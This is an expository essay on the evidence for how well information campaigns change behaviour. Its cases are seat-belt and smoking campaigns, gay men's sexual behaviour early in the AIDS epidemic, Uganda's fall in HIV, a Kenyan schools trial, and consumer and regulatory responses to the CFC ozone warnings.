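Many evaluations are too weak to show what a campaign did. CTRE reports that only nine of 24 published evaluations of seat-belt campaigns met minimal standards. Studies with weak designs do not always find much larger effects, though. Among the product campaigns, the median effect was 8.4 points in studies with the weakest designs and 7.7 in those with the strongest.

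The evaluations researchers can find may also be unusually favourable. Snyder and colleagues included only work published in refereed journals or scholarly books. If researchers and editors lose interest when a campaign achieves nothing, the published average will be too high. This publication bias could be one reason why campaigns appear more effective than they are in practice.

Most evaluations also end early. Taylor and colleagues' figures come from counts made a week or two before and after each campaign, so they cannot show whether drivers kept wearing their belts. Snyder and Hamilton found larger effects for campaigns lasting a year or less than for longer ones. This may be because people tire of a message, as teenagers apparently did with the anti-smoking broadcasts of the 1960s, or because organisers choose longer campaigns for harder problems.

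Other weaknesses in evaluations make campaigns look less effective than they are. People in a control community, for instance, may hear the same advice from national news, doctors or relatives. Several American and Finnish projects tried to prevent heart disease in whole communities during the 1970s and 1980s. Residents' health improved, but about as much as in places without a project. Wakefield and colleagues find it convincing that national campaigns on blood pressure and cholesterol contributed to this wider improvement. THCU cites figures showing that American stroke deaths fell by 1.6 per cent a year in the 12 years before the national blood pressure campaign began in 1972, and by 6 per cent a year in the next 12. Better treatment could account for some of the faster decline. Still, a local project that added little to a national campaign would look ineffective even if both used effective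 messages.

Small controlled experiments can also miss effects that build up through conversation, changing norms and new laws. A campaign about secondhand smoke, for example, might persuade few smokers to quit but increase support for a ban on smoking in restaurants. An experiment that shows messages to some households and not others would measure the small effect on quitting but miss the increased support for a ban.

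### Small effects on large audiences

A campaign that changes the behaviour of only a few people in a hundred can still matter if it reaches a large enough audience. Without enforcement, campaigns to stop an old behaviour persuade an average of three people in every 100. At that rate, a campaign that reached a million smokers would lead 30,000 to quit. A clinic that persuaded 30 in every 100 but treated only 10,000 smokers would lead 3,000 to quit.

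The US Food and Drug Administration ran an advertising campaign called The Real Cost, aimed at teenagers. *Association Between The Real Cost Media Campaign and Smoking Initiation Among Youths* estimates that the campaign kept 348,398 Americans aged 11 to 18 from starting to smoke between 2014 and 2016. That is roughly 1 per cent of the age group, a change that would be very hard to detect in a small trial. The estimate is uncertain because about nine in ten young people had seen the advertisements within seven months, which left few who hadn't to compare them with.

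How long a change lasts matters as much as how many people make it. Most tobacco dependence begins in adolescence, so a teenager who doesn't smoke in those years may never start, whereas a seat belt worn only during a two-week police campaign protects the driver only for those two weeks.

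## Sexual behaviour in the early AIDS epidemic

Acquired immune deficiency syndrome (AIDS) is the late stage of infection with HIV, a virus that slowly destroys the immune system. It was nearly always fatal before effective drugs existed. American doctors first described it among gay men in 1981. By 1987, a far larger share of gay men in New York and San Francisco had changed their sexual behaviour than the few per cent of people whom an average media campaign persuades. This change was harder than buckling a seat belt, and the police could not check who had made it because sex is private.

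### What gay men knew, and from whom

For *The Impact of AIDS on a Gay Community* (1989), Martin, Dean and colleagues interviewed gay and bisexual men in New York. Most remembered first hearing of AIDS in July 1981. For the next two years or more, doctors could see who was falling ill but did not know the cause. They had no test for the virus until 1985, when only 2 per cent of the men interviewed knew they were infected.

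Gay organisations began giving advice before anyone had identified the virus. In 1982 Gay Men's Health Crisis, a New York charity, used its newsletter to discuss how to reduce the risk. That year a San Francisco doctors' group, Bay Area Physicians for Human Rights, published a guide to Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer common among the early patients. In 1983 Richard Berkowitz and Michael Callen published a booklet, *How to Have Sex in an Epidemic*. As its title suggests, it was for men who were not going to give up sex. The federal government did not send a leaflet about AIDS to every household until 1988.

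In November 1983, McKusick, Horstman and Coates surveyed 655 gay men in San Francisco, some of whom went to bathhouses (clubs where men met for sex), for *AIDS and sexual behavior reported by gay men in San Francisco* (1985). Most knew the health guidelines, but those who knew them better did not behave differently. Behaviour was related to whether a man knew people in the advanced stages of AIDS, and to whether he used sex to relieve tension or express his gay identity. Men who went to bathhouses had changed little in the past year, while the others were having sex much less often with people they met in bars, bathhouses or parks.

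The guidelines may still have been necessary for anyone to change their behaviour, even though knowledge that nearly everyone has cannot explain why some people act on it and others don't.

The San Francisco AIDS Foundation, a local charity, later ran advertisements against unsafe sex, mainly in gay newspapers. CDC's *Self-Reported Behavioral Change Among Gay and Bisexual Men* describes telephone surveys of 500 men in August 1984, before the campaign, and 301 of the same men in April 1985. The share who were celibate, were monogamous or had unsafe sex only with a steady partner rose from 69 to 81 per cent. CDC did not attribute this rise to the advertisements, because it could not separate their effect from that of the many other sources of information about AIDS. McKusick and colleagues' survey also shows the change had begun well before the advertisements appeared.

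### Partners, condoms and gonorrhoea

Martin interviewed 745 New York men in 1985 for *The impact of AIDS on gay male sexual behavior patterns* (1987). They reported 78 per cent fewer sexual partners than before they heard of AIDS. Condom use during anal sex, which carries the highest risk of infection, had risen from 1.5 to 20 per cent.

Martin and colleagues then followed 624 of the men until 1987:

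| Share of men (per cent) | 1981 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unprotected receptive anal sex | 22.9 | 49.0 | 73.9 | 82.9 |
| No unprotected insertive anal sex | 14.9 | 43.4 | 70.2 | 77.1 |
| One partner | 8.1 | 14.0 | 16.2 | 18.6 |
| No partner | 2.7 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 6.9 |

Men mostly gave up anal sex or began using condoms for it. Few gave up sex altogether, and three-quarters still had more than one partner in 1987. About 85 per cent still had oral sex, which carries much less risk.

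These men were mostly white and had an average of 16.5 years of schooling, and better-educated people had also responded sooner to the smoking warnings. In 1985 the men were recalling their behaviour from four years earlier, so some may have exaggerated the change.

Clinic records do not depend on memory. CDC's *Declining Rates of Rectal and Pharyngeal Gonorrhea Among Males* reported that the rate of rectal and throat gonorrhoea among Manhattan men fell from 485 cases per 100,000 in 1980 to 201 in 1983. Gonorrhoea usually causes symptoms soon after infection, so its rate follows changes in behaviour much more closely than the rate of AIDS does.

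The share of the New York men who went to a bathhouse for sex also fell, from half in 1981 to 8 per cent in 1987. Officials in San Francisco and then New York acted to close bathhouses from late 1984, which probably explains part of that fall, but the drop in gonorrhoea came before they acted.

### Had the virus run out of people to infect?

New HIV infections fell steeply as well. *The San Francisco Men's Health Study* (Winkelstein, Samuel and colleagues, 1987) followed a sample of 1,034 single men from the part of the city where AIDS was most common. About 18.4 per cent of the uninfected gay and bisexual men in the study caught the virus each year between 1982 and 1984. By 1985 and early 1986 the yearly rate was between 3 and 5 per cent. Winkelstein, Wiley and colleagues (1988), in a later report from the same study, found that it had dropped to 0.7 per cent by late 1987.

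An epidemic can also slow down because most of the people it could infect already have the disease. This is called saturation, and it would produce a fall in infections even if nobody changed their behaviour. In its simplest form it does not fit the San Francisco figures, because they count infections only among men who were still uninfected. The share of men with the virus rose from 22.8 per cent in late 1982 to 48.6 per cent in late 1984, so the yearly risk to an uninfected man was

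$$1-\sqrt{\frac{100-48.6}{100-22.8}} \approx 0.184$$

An uninfected man's yearly risk of infection fell by about three-quarters. Having fewer men left to infect does not lower this risk, which depends roughly on how many risky acts he takes part in and how many of his partners carry the virus. By 1985 about half of the men carried it, so if behaviour had stayed the same, each risky act would have been more dangerous than in 1982 and the yearly risk should have risen.

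A stronger version of the saturation argument is that the men who took the most risks would have caught the virus first, leaving a more cautious group uninfected. Suppose that half of the uninfected men face a 35 per cent yearly risk of infection and the other half 3 per cent, an average of 19 per cent. After three years, most of the first group would have the virus, and the average risk among the men still uninfected would be about 10 per cent, even though nobody had changed their behaviour. If risk were spread more unevenly among the men, the average would fall further.

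This selection probably contributed to the decline, but there is reason to think that behaviour mattered more. Gonorrhoea can be cured and caught again, so running out of men to infect could not explain a fall in gonorrhoea. Risky practices in the San Francisco sample also fell by about 80 per cent between early 1985 and late 1987. If the share of infected partners had stayed the same, that change alone would have cut the yearly infection rate from 5.9 per cent to about 1.2, most of the way to the observed 0.7.

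The New York study also compared men who had been similarly sexually active before the epidemic. Among 135 men with at least 15 partners in the year before they heard of AIDS, 26 per cent of those who had stopped having receptive anal sex by 1985 carried the virus, compared with 64 per cent of those who had not. New infections in New York fell below 1 per cent a year, although this rate is based on only two new infections among 242 men. Nearly two-thirds of the men tested were still uninfected at the time, so a shortage of uninfected men is a poor explanation for the low rate.

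Newly infected people are also more likely to pass on the virus. aidsmap's *D for death, not A B or C, is main cause* describes estimates from Uganda that a newly infected person was more than four times as likely to transmit it in a single sex act as someone infected for longer. When behaviour change prevents some infections, fewer people are in this more infectious stage, so the epidemic slows further.

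The response came too late for many men. CDC's *Acquired Immunodeficiency Syndrome in the San Francisco Cohort Study, 1978-1985* covers men who had visited a clinic for sexually transmitted diseases. In a representative sample, 4.5 per cent had the virus in 1978 and 73.1 per cent in 1985. Nine of 60 uninfected men became infected over about 14 months in 1984 and 1985, though five of them had reduced their number of partners. So many possible partners were infected that having moderately fewer was no longer enough to keep a man safe.

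### Uganda

In Uganda, HIV spread mainly through sex between men and women. The share of pregnant women with the virus peaked at 21.1 per cent in 1991, then fell to 9.7 per cent by 1998 and about 6 per cent by 2000. HealthDay's *Uganda Sees Stunning Decline in AIDS Cases* reported a well-known explanation of the decline by Rand Stoneburner and Daniel Low-Beer, who in 2004 compared Uganda with nearby countries.

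Stoneburner and Low-Beer found that the share of Ugandans reporting a casual partner in the past year fell by 60 per cent between 1989 and 1995. In surveys taken in Kenya, Malawi and Zambia between 1996 and 1998, the share was close to Uganda's in 1989, and infection among pregnant women had not fallen as it had in Uganda. People in all four countries had heard of AIDS, so awareness could not explain the difference.

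Stoneburner and Low-Beer thought Ugandans had changed their behaviour because of how they heard about AIDS. In Uganda 82 per cent of women had learned about it from people they knew, compared with 40 to 65 per cent elsewhere. About nine in ten Ugandan adults knew someone who had AIDS or had died of it, compared with about seven in ten in the three neighbouring countries. The government had told people plainly that AIDS was fatal and recommended "zero grazing", or staying faithful to one partner. Low-Beer credited village meetings, chiefs, musicians, churches and care groups with spreading the message.

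One objection to this account is that HIV can become less common because infected people die. If 200 of 1,000 adults have the virus, and in a year 20 of them die and 10 others catch it, the infected share falls from 20 to 19.4 per cent even though the virus is still spreading. According to aidsmap, the researcher Maria Wawer argued that deaths were the main cause of the decline in Uganda's HIV prevalence.

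Deaths are a weaker explanation for the decline among young people, because few of them would have had the virus long enough to die. Among male army conscripts aged 19 to 22, the share infected fell from 18.6 per cent in 1991 to 8 per cent in 1996, so new infections must have fallen substantially in the years before. Deaths may still account for much of the decline among older adults, especially later, when people infected in the 1980s were dying.

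Researchers also disagree about condoms. Stoneburner and Low-Beer thought condoms played a small role, because Ugandans used them with casual partners about as often as people in neighbouring countries did, and large distribution programmes mostly came after infections had begun to fall. But *Changes in sexual behaviour leading to the decline in the prevalence*, a review of Ugandan evidence, describes 11 studies that surveyed the same kinds of people repeatedly, and condom use rose in all of them. Condoms may therefore have helped without explaining why Uganda did better than its neighbours.

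The data on behaviour are also uncertain. UNAIDS, the United Nations AIDS programme, had reported that casual sex fell by only 9 per cent among men and rose among women. Stoneburner and Low-Beer re-examined the data and concluded that UNAIDS was wrong. In a study that followed 1,204 people near Kampala, the share of men with two or more partners in the past six months fell from 43 per cent in 1987 to 12 per cent in 1992, which supports their conclusion. But people may have become less willing to admit to casual sex as the campaign made it less acceptable.

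The importance of personal networks is less certain than the fall in casual sex. Ugandans may have heard about AIDS from friends because fewer of them than their neighbours had a radio or newspaper, and may have known more victims because the epidemic began slightly earlier in Uganda. Slutkin (2006) noted that the way Uganda's changes came about was still in dispute. Comparing Uganda with only three neighbouring countries also cannot rule out the effect of other differences between them.

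### Telling Kenyan girls which partners carried more risk

A randomised trial provides stronger evidence about the effect of a warning's content. *Do Teenagers Respond to HIV Risk Information?* (Dupas, 2011) compared two kinds of lesson in 328 primary schools in western Kenya. In half of the schools, chosen at random, teachers were trained to give the national AIDS lessons, which told pupils to avoid sex before marriage and did not mention condoms.

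In 71 schools, also chosen at random, a visitor spent 40 minutes with the eighth grade, whose pupils were about 15. The pupils watched a short film about "sugar daddies", older men who give girls money or presents in return for sex. The visitor then wrote on the blackboard how common HIV was in a nearby city, by age and sex. It infected 4 per cent of boys aged 15 to 19 and 28 per cent of men aged 25 to 29. Before the visit, only 29 per cent of the girls knew that older men were more likely to be infected.

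Dupas used pregnancy to measure unprotected sex, because teenagers may not answer questions about sex truthfully. Among girls who did not hear the talk, 5.4 per cent had become pregnant or given birth within a year. The talk lowered that figure by 1.5 percentage points, or 28 per cent. The teacher training had no detectable effect on pregnancy, though pupils in the schools that received it learned more about HIV.

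Girls seem to have responded by choosing younger partners. Among those who became pregnant, the father was on average 1.7 years closer to the girl's age if she had heard the talk. Teenage boys in those schools reported having more sex, but pregnancies by boys of the girls' own age did not increase, perhaps because the girls used condoms with them.

The 28 per cent result is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, so chance could fairly easily have produced it. Dupas could not test whether the talk prevented HIV infections, because too few pupils had the virus to detect a difference. There was also some sign that older men who had been turned down approached younger girls in the same schools, who had not heard the talk. If so, some of the risk moved to those girls.

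### Why people responded

In all three cases people could reduce the danger without giving up sex. New York men used condoms or avoided the riskiest act, Ugandans kept to one partner, and Kenyan girls chose younger boys. Few people in the New York and Ugandan surveys chose abstinence. Among sexually experienced Ugandans asked in 1995 how they had changed their behaviour, over half said they had kept to one partner, while only 7 per cent of women and 10 per cent of men said they had stopped having sex. The Kenyan trial suggests that people need an alternative to abstinence, since the talk that identified a safer option worked better than the lesson that offered only abstinence.

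Knowing victims probably made the danger harder to dismiss, as it had for doctors who saw smokers die of lung cancer, but the evidence is mixed. In New York, men who had lost a lover or close friend to AIDS in the past year did not consistently take fewer risks than other men. By 1985 the deaths may have frightened the whole community so much that another death made little difference to a bereaved man's behaviour.

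Friends' opinions seem to have mattered too. Kelly and colleagues surveyed 526 men in gay bars in three cities and found that men's precautions were related to how acceptable they thought safer sex was among their peers. Part of this relationship could exist because men who use condoms assume that their friends do too. Peer pressure may be weaker within couples. In New York, men with a steady partner had more unprotected anal sex than single men, possibly because they trusted their partner or thought that using a condom would suggest distrust.

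The economist Emily Oster has argued that people respond less to HIV when they expect a short life. If someone who catches the virus at 20 will die of it at 30, a person who would otherwise live to 75 loses 45 years, but one who would otherwise die at 45 loses only 15. The second person therefore has less reason to give up pleasure or income to avoid infection. This could help explain why gay men in rich American cities changed their behaviour more than people in many African countries.

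Oster's argument is less useful for explaining Uganda's success, because Uganda was also poor. The Kenyan girls also responded to a single talk that did not raise their life expectancy. People who expect short lives may respond less to a warning, but apparently they can still respond when the danger is easy to avoid.

### After treatment began to work

From 1996, combinations of drugs allowed many people to live with HIV, which had been a fatal infection. Over the same decade, some gay men began taking more risks again. *Assessing the feasibility of harm reduction services for MSM* reports estimates that new infections in San Francisco fell from as many as 8 per cent of uninfected men a year in the mid-1980s to about 1 per cent in 1996, then rose to about 2.2 per cent by 2001.

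The change began before most patients had the drugs, so the drugs are unlikely to be the whole cause. At a Seattle clinic, gonorrhoea cases among men who have sex with men rose from 51 in 1994 to 115 in 1996, according to CDC, while visits by these men rose by only 17 per cent. In an earlier report on the Seattle area, CDC had suggested that men might be taking fewer precautions because infections had become rarer, or finding it hard to keep up abstinence or monogamy for years.

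Studies of people starting treatment do not support the simplest version of the theory either. *A meta-analysis of the efficacy of HAART on HIV transmission* (Jiang, Su and Borné, 2020) pooled studies of men who have sex with men and found that those who had started treatment were not significantly more likely to have unprotected anal sex. But these studies compared infected men, and treatment could still have made uninfected men less afraid, including those too young to have watched friends die.

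Sex without a condom has since become a less reliable sign of HIV risk. *Changes in the prevalence of self-reported sexually transmitted bacterial infections* reports that in two large European surveys, the share of men who had anal sex without a condom with their last casual partner rose by 62 per cent between 2010 and 2017. People whose treatment keeps HIV fully suppressed do not pass it on through sex, so some of these men may have been responding sensibly to a smaller risk. Condoms would still have protected them against other infections.

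## Aerosol sprays and the ozone layer: consumers, substitutes and the ban

An American who gave up hairspray in 1975 to save the ozone layer got almost nothing in return, unlike a New York man who protected himself by using a condom in 1985. The danger came from billions of cans, and one household's share made no measurable difference to anyone's risk of skin cancer. Even so, American spray cans' releases of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that destroy ozone, fell by 41 per cent before the ban took effect. *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978), a press release from the US Environmental Protection Agency, puts them at 511 million pounds in 1973 and about 300 million in 1977.

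### How CFCs destroy ozone

CFCs are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Chemists at General Motors discovered them in the 1920s, and the compounds replaced poisonous or flammable refrigerants. They hardly react with anything, so manufacturers later used them to propel sprays, blow bubbles into plastic foam and clean electronic parts. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air.

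Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out what would eventually happen to these gases and published their answer in *Nature* in June 1974. CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. Each atom then starts a cycle:

$$\text{Cl} + \text{O}_3 \rightarrow \text{ClO} + \text{O}_2$$

$$\text{ClO} + \text{O} \rightarrow \text{Cl} + \text{O}_2$$

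The second reaction releases the chlorine that entered the first, so it can attack more ozone. *Aerosol Sprays Timing the Phaseout*, an article by the American research institute Resources for the Future, put the loss at about 10,000 ozone molecules for each chlorine molecule. Ozone absorbs nearly all of the ultraviolet light that harms living things, so a thinner layer would cause more skin cancer and perhaps damage crops.

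In the 1970s nobody could observe the damage to the ozone layer. Scientists estimated that past releases had destroyed about 0.5 per cent of the ozone, while natural fluctuations could be as large as 5 per cent in either direction. The warning rested on laboratory chemistry and computer models, unlike the warnings about smoking and AIDS, which concerned people who were already dying.

Spray cans were the easiest CFC product to target. They accounted for about half of the CFCs used worldwide and released their gas as soon as someone pressed the button, whereas a refrigerator could hold its gas for years. According to Resources for the Future, home refrigeration produced less than 1 per cent of world releases, while antiperspirants, deodorants and hair products produced over half. Households could also manage without hairspray much more easily than without a refrigerator.

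### From the first warning to the ban

The article in *Nature* drew little reaction from the public or governments (Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues, 2021, *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*). Later in 1974, Rowland and Molina spoke at a meeting of the American Chemical Society and called for a ban on CFCs in products such as deodorant and hairspray. Consumer boycotts followed. The call gave people something specific to do, though it also brought the theory to far more people than a scientific journal could reach.

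In November 1974 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, petitioned for an immediate ban on CFC spray cans. Environmental Law Reporter's *Freon Endangers Ozone Layer, Increases Risk of Skin Cancer, NRDC Charges* (1975) describes the group's evidence, including a forecast by Michael McElroy of Harvard that the ozone layer would shrink by 10 per cent within 15 years. The National Academy of Sciences later estimated that the loss would begin at about 0.1 per cent a year, or roughly 1.5 per cent over 15 years. Americans who stopped buying sprays in 1975 were responding partly to a forecast that made the danger look much closer than it was.

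World use of CFCs had been growing by about 10 per cent a year, but it fell by about 15 per cent between 1974 and 1975. All of the fall was in the United States, and Resources for the Future attributed it to bad publicity.

On 17 June 1975 Sam Johnson, the head of Johnson Wax (now SC Johnson), announced that the company had removed CFCs from its production lines that day. NJIT's timeline *Additional Dates of Interest* ranks the company as the fifth-largest maker of aerosol sprays in the United States. The company took out full-page newspaper advertisements and planned a label telling buyers that its cans contained no gases "claimed to harm the ozone layer". Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, report that other large consumer-goods companies followed, putting at risk up to a quarter of the CFC business of DuPont, the largest producer.

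This resembles the competition among producers that Robinson, Viscusi and Zeckhauser thought could make a warning effective. Shoppers could not tell by looking at a can which propellant it contained, so worried shoppers had to avoid sprays altogether. Once one company labelled its cans CFC-free, rivals that still used CFCs could lose customers.

State governments also acted before the federal government. Oregon banned CFCs in sprays in June 1975, New York required a label, and legislators in a dozen states introduced bills. A federal task force recommended restrictions that year, but only if the National Academy of Sciences confirmed the danger. In July the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulated household cleaners, rejected NRDC's petition, citing a lack of evidence.

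The Academy reported in September 1976. It supported the theory and expected some regulation to be necessary, but saw no need to hurry. If CFC use continued at its 1973 rate, the eventual loss of ozone would be between 2 and 20 per cent, and most likely about 7. Halving CFC use in 1979 instead of 1977 would change the loss by no more than a sixth of 1 per cent and, more than a century later, might cause fewer than five extra deaths a year.

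Federal agencies began to announce a phase-out within a month. In November the safety commission granted the petition it had rejected the year before. Regulators acted sooner than the Academy had thought necessary. They could do this at little economic cost because most of the sprays were not essential and many companies were already abandoning CFCs.

In April 1977 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulated about 85 per cent of the products concerned, ordered warning labels on them. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) said the labels should encourage consumers to cut back during the phase-out. The labels were required only on goods shipped after October 1977, so they can account for very little of the fall up to that year.

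The agencies issued the final ban in March 1978. Companies had to stop making CFCs for most sprays on 15 October, stop filling cans with them on 15 December, and stop shipping those cans between states on 15 April 1979. Asthma inhalers, some insecticides and a few other products were exempt. EPA told consumers that they might not notice any difference, because many producers had already switched.

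### Who or what reduced the releases

The amount of CFCs released depends on the number of cans and on how much CFC the average can contains:

$$\text{releases} = \text{cans} \times \text{CFC per can}$$

Consumers who avoid sprays reduce the number of cans sold, and companies that change propellant reduce the amount of CFC per can. EPA's totals combine the two effects. Healthcare Packaging's *A Fresh Take on Aerosols* reports a claim by Dan Minogue, a packaging consultant, that the ozone crisis reduced the number of aerosols on the American market by a third. If that had happened by 1977, CFC per can would have fallen by only 12 per cent, and fewer cans would account for about three-quarters of the decline in EPA's total. But Minogue was speaking a quarter of a century later and may have been describing a longer period. If the number of cans had fallen by only a sixth by 1977, CFC per can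 would have fallen by 30 per cent, and fewer cans would account for about a third of the decline.

The recession, which lasted from late 1973 to early 1975, may have caused some of the decline in spray cans. If the United States accounted for half of world CFC use and for all of the 15 per cent fall in world use in 1975, its own use must have dropped by about 30 per cent that year. Sprays produced roughly 60 per cent of American CFC emissions, so their use would have had to fall by half to explain this alone, which is more than EPA recorded over four years. These are rough figures from different sources, but they suggest that other uses fell as well. The recession could have reduced uses such as car air conditioning, which fear of spray cans would not have affected.

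Recession is unlikely to be the main cause, however, because Western Europe had one too. A study for the European Commission, *Social and Economic Implications of Controlling the Use of Chlorofluorocarbons* (Kendall, Bevington and Crayston, 1978), found that sales of the two main CFCs in the European Economic Community (EEC) in 1977 were slightly higher than consumption in 1974.

The effect of expected regulation is harder to isolate. The steepest fall came in 1975, when one federal agency refused to consider a ban and none had yet proposed one. People who bought a roll-on deodorant that year were almost certainly not preparing for a law. Companies might have been, since Congress was holding hearings and several states were drafting bills. By 1977 every manufacturer knew that a ban was coming. A company that changed propellant then could have been trying to reassure customers, save money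 or meet the deadline, and the totals would be the same in each case.

The market also influenced the law. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, consumer pressure was already reducing demand when the federal agencies proposed their phase-out. As with early restrictions on smoking, regulators found it easier to ban something that people were giving up.

The size of the effect also depends on what would have happened without the warning. If American spray cans would have kept releasing 511 million pounds a year, the reduction by 1977 was 211 million. If releases would have grown by 5 per cent a year, they would have reached 621 million, and the reduction was about 321 million. Growth was probably slower for sprays than for other uses, because some aerosol companies were already switching to cheaper gases or using less propellant before 1974.

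Under either assumption, the voluntary changes left about 300 million pounds a year for the ban to deal with. Companies might have given up much of that without the ban, but they had less reason to hurry once public attention moved on.

### Cheaper gases and their drawbacks

The main substitutes were hydrocarbons, chiefly propane, butane and isobutane. They cost less than CFCs and push out a spray in much the same way, but they are highly flammable. Factories that filled cans with them needed new safety equipment, and some could not store the gas safely at their sites. Carbon dioxide and other compressed gases were less of a fire risk, but their pressure dropped as the can emptied. Hand pumps needed no gas but could not easily produce a fine, even mist.

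CFCs had none of these faults, so many companies had kept paying more for them. New valves made the change easier by allowing manufacturers to mix hydrocarbons with water, even in personal products where water had seemed unsuitable.

In 1977 EPA estimated that the aerosol industry might lose $169 million to $267 million a year for four years after a ban. Consumers might save $58 million to $240 million a year, because products without CFCs typically cost 8 to 19 cents less. CPSC expected the ban to affect between a third and a half of the 2.4 billion cans sold each year, or 0.8 to 1.2 billion. Saving 8 to 19 cents on each of these gives a similar range, $64 million to $228 million. This assumes the cheaper products were equally good, though people who liked a very fine, dry spray might have disagreed.

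Some producers gained as well. SC Johnson's own history, *Taking CFCs Out of Aerosols*, says the company eventually saved millions of dollars by using propane and isobutane. The company also presents its decision as a sacrifice. Other executives accused Johnson of recklessness, and the company withdrew from the aerosol business in several countries where it had no alternative ready. The decision could have been both a sacrifice and a saving, since the costs came first and the savings later.

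Minogue said that, 26 years after the ban, many Americans still believed that spray cans contained CFCs and felt guilty about buying them.

### Europe had the same substitutes

Europeans had access to the same research and hydrocarbons, but hardly changed what they bought. Factories in the EEC filled 1,874 million cans in 1976 and 1,867 million in 1977. Sales of CFCs for aerosols fell by about 8 per cent, so manufacturers were putting a little less CFC in each can.

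A cheap substitute was therefore not enough to make the warning effective. Publicity was one difference between the United States and Europe. Kendall and colleagues noted that the public was most anxious in the United States, though by 1978 Europeans also knew the issue well and their environmental groups were campaigning for restrictions.

European producers also had more to lose from a ban. Aerosols accounted for 70 per cent of the EEC's sales of the two main CFCs, compared with 38 per cent elsewhere. Kendall and colleagues calculated that a ban would leave CFC plants running at less than 40 per cent of capacity, too little to be viable. Citing American experience, they still concluded that aerosol makers could convert successfully with five years' notice.

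European governments mostly asked for more research. In May 1978 the EEC's member states agreed to encourage industry to look for alternatives, and the West German aerosol industry promised to use 25 per cent less CFC in 1979. The Netherlands required a label, and Sweden banned CFCs in most sprays in 1979. Elsewhere in Western Europe companies kept selling CFC sprays, and Maxwell and Briscoe cite an estimate that American producers lost about 20 per cent of the world market by acting alone.

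### Refrigerators, foam and solvents

The other uses of CFCs were harder to replace. The older refrigerants were toxic, flammable or inefficient, and manufacturers knew of no other gas that would insulate as well inside rigid foam. Electronics companies valued one CFC as a solvent because it cleaned circuit boards without damaging them. Sales in the EEC show the difference:

| Use | 1976 (thousand tons) | 1977 (thousand tons) | Change (per cent) |
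|---|---|---|---|
| Aerosols | 182.1 | 167.8 | −8 |
| Refrigeration and air conditioning | 20.9 | 20.5 | −2 |
| Foam plastics | 42.5 | 46.2 | +9 |
| Solvents and other uses | 16.0 | 17.7 | +10 |

Consumers could do little about these uses. Someone buying a sofa or a radio did not know it was made with CFCs, and had no CFC-free version to choose. By the mid-1980s, growth in CFC use for refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than offset the decline caused by the American aerosol ban.

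Willi and colleagues argue that governments could have done much more in the 1970s with the technology they had. Mechanics could have let less gas leak when they serviced air conditioners, and HCFC-22, a chemical already in production, could have replaced some refrigerants. Later events partly support this argument. In January 1988, after a year of research, AT&T and Bell Laboratories announced a cleaner made from plant oils that could replace half of the main CFC solvent. There had been no substitute earlier partly because there had been little reason to look for one. But Willi and colleagues chose their measures knowing which ones had worked, and they accept that governments in the 1970s had legitimate reasons to wait.

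### The ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol

In 1980 EPA proposed to extend controls beyond aerosols, after the Academy raised its forecast of ozone loss to 16 per cent. DuPont helped to organise an industry lobby, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to oppose this. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, the lobby was hardly needed, because the public had lost interest once CFCs were out of spray cans. The Academy then lowered its forecast to between 2 and 4 per cent, the Reagan administration was reluctant to regulate, and the proposal was not adopted. The success with sprays may have made it harder to control other uses of CFCs.

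Diplomats continued to work on ozone depletion. The United Nations Environment Programme had begun organising to protect the atmosphere in 1975, and in March 1985 it secured the Vienna Convention, a framework that countries could later use to negotiate controls.

Two months later the British scientists Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling drastically each spring. Atmospheric scientists had predicted a smaller decline, spread over many decades. They did not yet agree on whether CFCs were causing the Antarctic loss. Maxwell and Briscoe think this disagreement hardly mattered politically, because a "hole" alarmed people in a way that a downward trend never could.

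The ozone hole was the visible event that the 1974 warning had lacked, but other factors also contributed to what followed. Countries had already adopted the Vienna Convention before the hole was reported. CFC production was also growing again, and in 1986 DuPont's own scientists calculated that this growth would cause significant ozone loss in almost every case they tested.

In September 1987 the United States and more than 20 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halve CFC production from its 1986 level by 1998. According to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993), the parties agreed in 1990 to end production by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. It also reports that the United States divided its shrinking quota among companies as tradable permits and that Congress taxed CFCs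 in 1989.

A treaty on CFCs was easier to enforce because few companies made them. The United States had five producers and the EEC had ten, so governments could control the gases at a few factories instead of in millions of homes.

### Whether DuPont led or followed

DuPont had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. In 1975 it promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. It also lobbied Congress to wait two or three years before acting, and warned that CFC-related industries employed more than 200,000 Americans. In September 1986 it became the first major producer to support international limits. Researchers disagree about whether DuPont's substitutes made the Montreal Protocol possible or the treaty created the market for them.

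The history of DuPont's research suggests that regulation came before substitutes. The company spent about $70 million looking for substitutes in the late 1970s, when it faced the threat of controls, and stopped when the threat receded. Its chemists had found several candidates, but all were too toxic or too expensive. DuPont expected the eventual replacements to cost 5 to 10 times as much as CFCs, and no customer would pay that while CFCs were legal.

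The company revived the research in 1986, then spent over $30 million in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989. In 1988 it still thought substitutes for the main uses, particularly refrigeration, were at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. ACHR News' *Still Developing Environmentally Safer Refrigerants* dates the company's first commercial blends of the new refrigerants to 1991.

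In *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, Falkner (2005) disputes that governments simply forced companies to innovate. The negotiators never seriously considered funding research on substitutes themselves, so they relied on the chemical industry to tell them what was feasible. The argument for a phase-out became much stronger when the industry conceded that it could develop substitutes within about five years. The 1987 treaty also left HCFCs uncontrolled. These chemicals, related to CFCs but less damaging to ozone, were among the replacements that DuPont and its competitors planned to sell.

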